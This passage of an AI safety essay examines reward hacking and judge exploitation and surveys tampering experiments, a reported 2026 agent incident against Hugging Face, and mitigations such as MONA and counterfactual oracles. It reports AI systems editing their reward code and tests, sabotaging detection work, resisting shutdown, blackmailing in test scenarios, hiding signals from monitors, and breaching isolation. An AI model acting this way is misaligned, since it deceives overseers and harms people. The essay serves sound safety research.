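To learn more, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. The reward goes up because the camera produces it. The agent concludes that the reading was always its goal, and from then on it gains more by controlling the camera than by improving the world. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, the three researchers concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. They expect the agent to keep securing its control of the reward, using resources that people need.

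The argument rests on six assumptions, and a system that writes one text and then stops doesn't meet all of them.

| Assumption | Does a text-only, single-answer system meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It can, since a language model knows a lot about judges and training |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on that understanding | Not within a task, because it stops before it sees the result of any experiment |
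| It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended goal and against the reward signal | Possibly, since a restriction to text doesn't affect this |
| Experiments that tell the two goals apart cost little | No, because its only possible experiment is the answer itself |
| With a rich enough range of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | No, if the text reaches only a judge that reads it |
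| An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | Only in part, because it has a single move |

The assumption that the system has a rich range of actions fails most clearly. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, an explainer on the paper, also says this assumption doesn't hold for an AI system with restricted actions. But a person who reads the system's text can do things the system can't, so the system is much more restricted with a frozen judge than with an engineer who can edit the scoring guide.

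Whether the assumptions about experiments hold depends on how long the agent expects to keep collecting rewards. Suppose it expects 1,000 more scores and earns 7 points each time for honest work. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its goal is the reading itself, in which case tampering would earn 9 points each time. If it tampers once and the hypothesis is false, it loses the 7 points for that task. The expected loss is 0.99 × 7 ≈ 6.9 points and the expected gain is 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20 points, so the experiment is worth trying. With only one score to come, the expected gain falls to 0.02 points, well below the expected loss.

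In practice, the training algorithm tries out different answers for a single-answer policy. It can find that a made-up verdict gets a higher score from the judge, but it can't find that editing a file would also raise the score if no text the policy writes ever leads to an edit.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent plans in an unknown environment to achieve a goal it has learned. Critics doubt that an agent that understands its reward will necessarily pursue it. One compares such an agent to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about. The reply is that an agent's deeper reasons don't matter if it keeps revising its idea of success to fit the rewards it observes and then pursues that. Another critic points out that a video game player who doesn't want points from cheating behaves differently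 from one who simply wants points. The two may play identically until they can cheat, so ordinary training scores can't settle the dispute.

### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave models such an opportunity in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious abuse. At first, a model could score well by agreeing with the user's political views. Later, it could edit a checklist so that unfinished work counted as done. In a final task, which the researchers used only for testing, the model could change the code that calculated its own reward.

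A model trained on the whole series of tasks changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In seven of these, it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

The difference between the models is too large to be chance, so some of the habit spread to a kind of action that training had never rewarded. But we can't infer from the rate what flattery alone would lead to, because the model had already learned to edit a checklist before it encountered the reward code. Training on the early tasks increased cheating on later ones, which is some evidence that learning to flatter can lead to tampering with files. These models are also old, so we can learn little about current ones from a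 rate of 1 in 730.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to judged text. It fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting weak scoring methods in small, harmless tasks, such as writing poetry or simple functions. The fine-tuned models preferred less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice. When they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave them high rewards. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also tried to avoid shutdown.

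Preferring an ignorant grader means having a preference about the judge, as well as about what to put in an answer. However, the models learned by copying finished examples of cheating. A policy that discovers one useful phrase through its scores gets a much less explicit lesson, and may learn only that phrase.

### Cheating on tests and broader misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through synthetic documents or instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic coding tasks that were open to such cheating. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking,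 it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

That sabotage comes close to acting on the judge, since it weakens a system that would catch cheating. Yet when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers call this method *inoculation prompting*.

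In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

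The researchers then measured misbehaviour with a broad set of automated conversations and two office scenarios. In one scenario, the model learned that the company was about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it had information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat. When the instructions called cheating acceptable, misalignment stayed close to the level of models that never cheated.

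The result of that instruction is hard to explain if only a desire for a high score spreads. Models trained with and without the instruction learned to cheat equally well, so they should have learned that desire equally well. The result fits better with the idea that a model infers what kind of assistant it is from what it does. On this account, a model that cheats against its developers' wishes becomes more like an assistant that works against them in general, while a model that is allowed to cheat has no reason to infer that it is that kind of assistant.

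If this explanation holds for judged text, how a policy influences its judge would matter. A policy that wrongly adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 has broken no rule it could recognise, even if the judge rewards the mistake. It is more plainly cheating if it invents a rule so that it can refuse to write an essay. Steering the judge's assessment would then be more likely to lead to wider misbehaviour than exploiting the judge's errors, though none of these experiments compares the two.

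Jose and Stastny mention, however, that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same kind of instruction in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach their own model beforehand that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and kept to that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's statements about cheating to predict how learning to cheat will change it.

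In both studies the reward came from passing programming tests, and no judge read and scored the model's text. The scores that Jose and Stastny report also average ten measures, only some of which concern oversight. They are stronger evidence that cheating can lead to broad misbehaviour than that it leads to attacks on the source of the reward.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding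 how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the search for solutions online as a primary cause, but also says that the agents often reasoned about how to satisfy the scorer. Many agents believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. It made no such check, so their efforts to understand and satisfy it did not improve their scores.

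These agents had tools, long tasks and a route to the internet. The incident shows what score-seeking can do with that much access, but it doesn't measure how often a policy that can only write a text would try to influence its judge. The tasks were also unusual, since 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. An agent that can't do its task can score well only by acting on the scorer, whereas a policy that can write a decent footbridge assessment can score well by writing one.

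The incident is also a problem for any argument that relies only on what training rewards, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Training that credited each agent only with its own score would have given them no obvious reason to do this. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately work together, so the agents may have carried a habit over to a setting where it wasn't rewarded. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques in the tests.

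The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. The investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and to read them they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though many tried to hide signs of cheating from the scorer. This suggests that they were more preoccupied with the scorer than hostile to oversight in general, but Hugging Face suffered the attack whatever their motive.

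### One model in two settings

Companies use the same models to write text and to operate computers, so a model that learned to act on the scorer in long tasks with tools may keep that disposition when it only writes assessments. This possibility weakens one potential defense of the tool-like view, that all this is irrelevant to a policy without tools.

Whether learning to please a judge leads a model to act on the judge by other means depends on how strongly the behaviour is tied to the setting in which the model learned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this tie can be strong. They trained models on mixtures of harmless conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. When 20 per cent of the examples contained flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. When instructed to format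 its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers to 22.3 per cent of the same questions, which had nothing to do with programming.

After training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour, models could still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment, and instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger it even if they meant the opposite. Less misalignment remained when models learned from their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear.

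MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar separation in the model that had learned to cheat. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools. OpenAI likewise found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems in the hacking tests could drop more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product.

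This evidence suggests that a disposition learned with tools will often stay hidden when a model writes an ordinary assessment, so clean assessments don't show that it is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant cues could bring out such a disposition. In a judged task, the cue might be a mention of a score or a grader, which many assignments contain. They didn't test such mentions, and their models learned from examples, not rewards.

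If the disposition does appear in text, a frozen judge gives less protection than the incentive argument suggests. Training against one doesn't reward lasting influence, but the policy may already tend towards it from other training. The agents in the July incident kept working on a scorer even when it gained them nothing. The tendency could still affect the developers who read the outputs. It could also make attempts to steer the judge more common at the start of training, so training would find the judge's weaknesses sooner.

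Two experiments would test the step directly. In the first, researchers would train one copy of a model on a frozen judge's scores for text and another on true answers, then give both copies tools and access to a scoring file. If the copy trained on the judge's scores edits the file more often, score-seeking has spread from text to action. In the second, they would let a model learn to cheat in tasks with tools. Then, before any training on text, they would have it write assessments and count its attempts to steer the judge. Both experiments should include instructions that mention a grader and instructions that don't, because the answer may depend on that cue.

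Real incidents could provide further evidence if companies investigated their causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such cases and examine the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. For judged systems, they would also need to find out whether the model had first learned to persuade a grader with words.

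## Can the design of training keep the influence small?

Short lists of answers, a debate opponent and a larger β all make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit. Developers can also change what earns a reward and what the policy knows, so that training is less likely to favour influencing the judge. Each of these changes counters some forms of influence but not others, and most make the system less useful.

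### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual Oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose engineers ask it for *F*, the load in tonnes at which a scale model of the footbridge will fail. Before anyone sees its answer *o*, a random draw decides what happens next. Nineteen times in twenty, the engineers switch the Oracle off with a reward of zero and then read the answer. One time in twenty, software hides the answer for good, waits for the load test and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The reward is

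R = I · S(F, o),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². When the answer stays hidden, the average reward is

E[−(F − o)² | hidden] = −Var(F | hidden) − (E[F | hidden] − o)².

A hidden answer can't affect the load test, so the Oracle has no control over the first term. It makes the second term zero by reporting its honest expectation of *F*. When the engineers read the answer, the reward is zero however they react, so the Oracle gains nothing by frightening them or persuading them to release it.

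The design therefore removes any incentive to steer human readers or have a lasting influence on them, however intelligent the Oracle is. This assumes that the Oracle optimizes only for its reward on the current question and can't affect the random draw. The answers may still affect people, but training doesn't select answers for those effects.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the Oracle's prediction. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the Oracle predicted 6. A small neural network learned from the hidden predictions alone, and its error on them fell to zero. Its published predictions stayed wrong because publication changed the profits.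 An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that figure would make it correct (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual Oracle's published predictions lack this kind of accuracy, but readers learn from them what would have happened without the forecast.

An Oracle trained this way also learns slowly. If one answer in twenty stays hidden, the engineers must ask 20,000 questions to obtain 1,000 training examples. Each question needs a result that software can measure, which rules out many useful questions. Asking whether a medical treatment will work helps only if someone carries out the treatment when the answer stays hidden. After hiding one Oracle's answer, the engineers also mustn't ask another Oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world that the second has influenced.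 Commenters noted that this could happen by accident if several organisations ran such Oracles with separate random draws.

Critics object that the design only moves the problem from the readers to the automatic checker. A very capable Oracle might find an answer that corrupts the checking software, and nobody would notice because nobody reads the hidden answers. One response is to use a checker so simple that there is little to corrupt, such as one that only subtracts one number from another. That works when the answer is a failure load, but not when it is a 1,000-word assessment, which software can grade only by using another language model. In that case the design amounts to training against a frozen judge, which leaves error exploitation and steering possible.

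### Rewarding each step separately

In a task with several steps, an early step can affect how the judge scores a later one. Suppose the policy first drafts a checklist for the reviewer and then writes the footbridge assessment, which the reviewer scores using that checklist. An easy checklist will raise the later score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes the incentive to write such a checklist. The training is myopic because it rewards each step without counting later rewards. The overseer supplies the foresight by approving steps that look useful for the rest of the task.

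For step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of *r_i* + *r_{i+1}* + *r_{i+2}* + …, where *r_i* is the reward for that step. MONA favours the action with the highest *r_i* + *A_i*, where *A_i* is the overseer's approval. If approval is the only reward for the checklist itself, the numbers in the checklist example might be as follows.

| Checklist | Overseer's approval | Expected score of the later assessment | Total under ordinary training |
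|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours the easy checklist, while MONA favours the thorough one because it compares only the overseer's approvals. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that the easy checklist is a trick. But if the overseer prefers the easy checklist because it looks tidier, MONA will favour it too.

Farquhar and colleagues ran one experiment on simulated loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to grant the loan. A second, frozen model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The first model could therefore get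 more reward by hiding nationality in the rewritten text.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed nationality through tone, and scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. The average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor detected almost nothing. The model neutrally described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but wrote that those of an otherwise identical English teacher needed "careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

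The monitor's penalty may not be why the model learned to hide nationality. The researchers later found that in one run they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly. A policy can therefore start a task already inclined to conceal things, even if the task doesn't reward concealment. To check that MONA does more than preserve good behaviour, the researchers also started it from a policy that already cheated in a small grid world, and training with MONA removed the cheating.

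Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In another of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the program could still detect each test and return the expected result without solving the problem. They use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a human rater expect a good outcome.

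If a judge scores an assessment only once, the assessment is a single step, so MONA does not stop it from exploiting the judge's errors or steering the judge. However, over a series of assessments, MONA removes the incentive for lasting influence, because scores given in April no longer count toward the reward for text written in March. Ordinary training on ratings of individual chatbot replies already works this way.

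### Approving steps without seeing the outcome

MONA loses its advantage if approval depends on what the step leads to. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model decide on each loan from the rewritten application, then based their approval on the result. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to sway the frozen model. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who spotted the hidden signal would predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the text without knowing why.

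The overseer therefore has to judge each step without seeing its results. In a 2020 critique, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this would make myopic training uncompetitive. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the response and reward the agent if the response is good. In myopic training, the overseer has to decide straight away whether the email was a good idea. Ngo expected overseers to do this by imagining the outcome and rating it, and saw little reason not to wait for the actual outcome. But if they wait and then approve all the steps that led to an outcome they like, they also approve any steps that manipulated them into liking it.

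A defender of myopic training replied that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward for outcomes. In a well-known example, a system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points, and a person approving its individual moves would have stopped it. The defender also hoped that debate or similar methods would make the overseer more capable than the agent. Both sides accepted that myopic training doesn't ensure myopic thinking. They disagreed mainly about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences.

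Ngo's objection is weaker for a written deliverable. An engineer can recalculate the loads in an assessment without waiting to see whether the bridge stands, so a myopic judge loses little. The objection is much stronger for a research plan, whose value may not appear until someone has carried it out.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may limit what a system can achieve. They doubt that it could find a move like the one that baffled expert players in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance. They consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and recommend it for future ones whose work people can no longer evaluate reliably. In the programming experiment, though, the policy trained with MONA earned a lower observed reward than the ordinary one but did better on hidden tests. When the reward is faulty, some of the reward a myopic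 system gives up does not reflect real performance.

A developer who can't pay people to approve every step will train a model to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid world, where the agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the data that Farquhar's team released, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA with exact approval led to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent of cases and no cheating. Heath replaced the exact approval with the difference between two learned predictions, one of intended behaviour and one of cheating. The best run again produced no cheating, but produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

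Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run took 1,536 steps and the original took about a million. An agent that hasn't yet learned to push one box into the hole is unlikely to have learned a trick that requires two. The result therefore doesn't show whether a learned approver would resist a competent policy.

### Taking freedom away from the judge

Neither design improves the judge itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of attempts to do so in working systems that review contracts and code. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt, and a judge's verdicts help decide which version to keep. One of these systems produced the prompt that gained a judge's approval by using vocabulary the judge favored. The prompt told the reviewing model to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of such terms, although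 nobody had told the optimizing model that the judge favored them.

Wahi first tried to improve a judge by rewriting its scoring guide. The judge rated the quality of 54 collections of computer code from 1 to 5, and initially matched the reference rating exactly in 46.3 per cent of cases. After four rounds of stricter definitions and new rules, exact agreement had fallen to 42.6 per cent. Wahi then made the judge write its explanation before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9 per cent. Wahi concludes that enforced restrictions work better than instructions a judge can disregard.

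The evidence for this is thin. The 51.9 per cent figure represents 28 matches out of 54, compared with 25 at the start and 23 in the preceding round, and each figure comes from a single run. Engineers rated only 15 of the collections, and a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the rest. More importantly, Wahi tested the new order on a different judge from the one that rewarded keywords, and measured how well that judge rated ordinary code, not how well it withstood optimization. Invented rules still misled the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained, and reasoning before the verdict made false approvals more common for one judge that Zhao and colleagues tested. Putting the explanation first may make a judge more accurate, but nothing here suggests that it makes the judge hard to exploit.

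Wahi has a better case for letting fixed rules overrule the judge. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for each one. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A policy can evidently benefit from errors in the scoring software as well as the judge's.

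In the later design, simple programs limit how much each revision may change, search it for instructions to read files, and check that the output keeps its format. A model reviews the revisions that pass, but it can't overrule a rejection. The system then runs the revised prompt and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. In about 50 rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of the changes had passed the programs and the model's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

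None of these rules was written for a trick like the keyword preamble, which Wahi describes as formally permissible. The preamble raised the measured pass rate, so the test run wouldn't have caught it either. Any list of rules covers only what its writers anticipated. Wahi warns that all the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and the work covered only two fields. The optimization changed prompts, not weights, so the study can't show how well the safeguards would hold up against reinforcement learning.

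Rules work best where they can check part of the task itself. Developers could have a program recalculate the loads in each footbridge assessment and give a score of 0 if the loads are wrong, whatever score the judge gives. A false claim about an independent office then couldn't make up for bad arithmetic. The judge would still assess everything else, including whether the policy chose the right loads to calculate. Strict rules can also penalize good work. One of Wahi's programs required a quoted passage to overlap enough with a reference quotation, so it failed correct answers that left out irrelevant words.

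### Withholding knowledge of people

A system that knows nothing about people can't plan to persuade them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about AI designs that rely on models of human preferences or thinking. They want safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without such models, though they acknowledge that human models seem hard to avoid.

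One concern is whether human checks are independent. If developers have trained a system to produce what people approve of, people's approval is weaker evidence that the system is good. OpenAI had this problem when users liked a version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' ratings. A critic of the proposal thought independent checks mattered much less than getting the training right. The critic also argued that a system needs some information about people before a human check of its behaviour can be reasonable.

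A judged system that knows nothing about people is very unlikely to plan lasting influence, but it can still exploit a judge's errors without understanding the judge. If a program that knows only structural mechanics chooses the thickness of each beam, and the judge overrates thick beams, training will make the program choose thicker ones.

Language models learn from human writing, so developers can't remove a model's knowledge of people without removing most of what makes it useful. Explaining a weld defect to an engineer, for example, requires some idea of what engineers know. Developers could instead divide the work, so that a program without language designs a bridge, a simulation scores the design, and a language model explains it without being rewarded for how people respond to the explanation. This suits tasks in which a simulation can measure quality, but not tasks such as writing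 a legal memo, where the text is the product.

A more practical measure is to withhold particular facts from the policy, such as who will judge the output, what that person has liked before, and even that a judge exists. This makes it harder for a policy to target susceptible reviewers, as the policies trained by Williams and colleagues did, and it sacrifices little when the task doesn't depend on the reader. Such measures can fail, however. In the loan experiment, the rewriting step was supposed to keep nationality from the deciding step, but training rewarded the model for passing it on. Developers can hide information more reliably by never giving it to the policy.

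### Measuring what remains

Developers can look for leftover influence with a *held-out judge*, one whose scores play no part in training. The training judge's score is again quality plus error, *J* = *q* + *e*, and the held-out judge's is *J′* = *q* + *e′*. If *J* rises more than *J′* during training, the difference between the two increases is

ΔJ − ΔJ′ = Δe − Δe′.

True quality cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores, and so does any error that both judges make. A widening gap is therefore good evidence that the policy has exploited the training judge, but if no gap appears, the policy may have fooled both. Liu and colleagues trained a policy that also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in its training. A held-out judge from a different model family, or a person, is likely to share fewer errors with the training judge. The judge also has to stay held out. If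 developers compare twenty trained policies and release the one it scores highest, they have begun to optimize against it.

Testing on held-out *tasks* doesn't show whether a system is influencing its judge if the same judge scores them. Wahi split 100 contracts into 81 for optimization and 19 for testing, and the pass rates rose by 11.1 and 10.5 percentage points, respectively. Wahi takes the similar increases as evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is only two contracts out of 19, and a language model judged both groups, so a phrase that made it more likely to pass a contract would raise both rates alike.

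A sample of ground truth avoids the problem of shared errors, but it can take a lot of expert time. Suppose the judge's errors vary from one assessment to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point. To estimate the average error to within 0.1 points with 95 per cent confidence, experts would have to grade about (1.96 × 1 / 0.1)² ≈ 384 assessments. At four hours each, the grading would take more than 1,500 hours, and developers would have to repeat it as the policy changes.

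The sample also has to be separate from the examples developers used to tune the judge. One of Wahi's judges matched the reference rating for 80 per cent of the 15 collections of code used to tune its prompt, but for only 51.9 per cent of all 54. Part of the gap may come from the reference ratings themselves, since a model wrote most of those outside the tuning set.

Stopping training before performance declines requires even more data. Kenton and colleagues observed a peak accuracy of 72.6 per cent. Near that level, a developer who tests each saved version on a different set of problems needs about 3,800 problems per version to distinguish a fall of 2 percentage points from chance, or about 600 for a fall of 5 points. Testing every version on the same problems reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty then matter less. Mathematics has plenty of problems with known answers,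 but few fields have thousands of expert-graded reports.

Without ground truth, developers can only guess when to stop training, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the strength of a KL penalty is also hard to set. Distance from the starting model doesn't measure how dangerous or hard to supervise the new behaviour is. Developers could train a similar policy against the same judge on a task with known answers, find the distance at which the policy's accuracy peaks, and stop the real training at that distance. But this gives only a rough estimate, because the peak depends on how much the policy can still improve at each task and on which errors the judge makes there.

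Developers can test whether a passage steers the judge without knowing the true quality of the whole text. They can delete a suspicious passage, have the judge score the text again, and ask an expert what the passage was worth. If deleting the sentence about the independent office lowers an assessment's score by two points and makes the judge start checking the arithmetic, the sentence was steering the judge. This test works only for passages that someone suspects. It would have missed the signal in the loan summaries, which was spread across the tone of the text and which the researchers found by changing the applicant's nationality.

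Developers could detect lasting influence on human reviewers by asking them to rescore the same 50 old assessments every few months. A second group of reviewers, who never see the policy's work, would do the same. If only the first group becomes more lenient toward assessments that don't discuss fatigue in welds, the policy's work has probably changed that group's standards. Reviewers can also learn from good assessments, so an expert would still have to decide whether the new scores are better or worse than the old ones.
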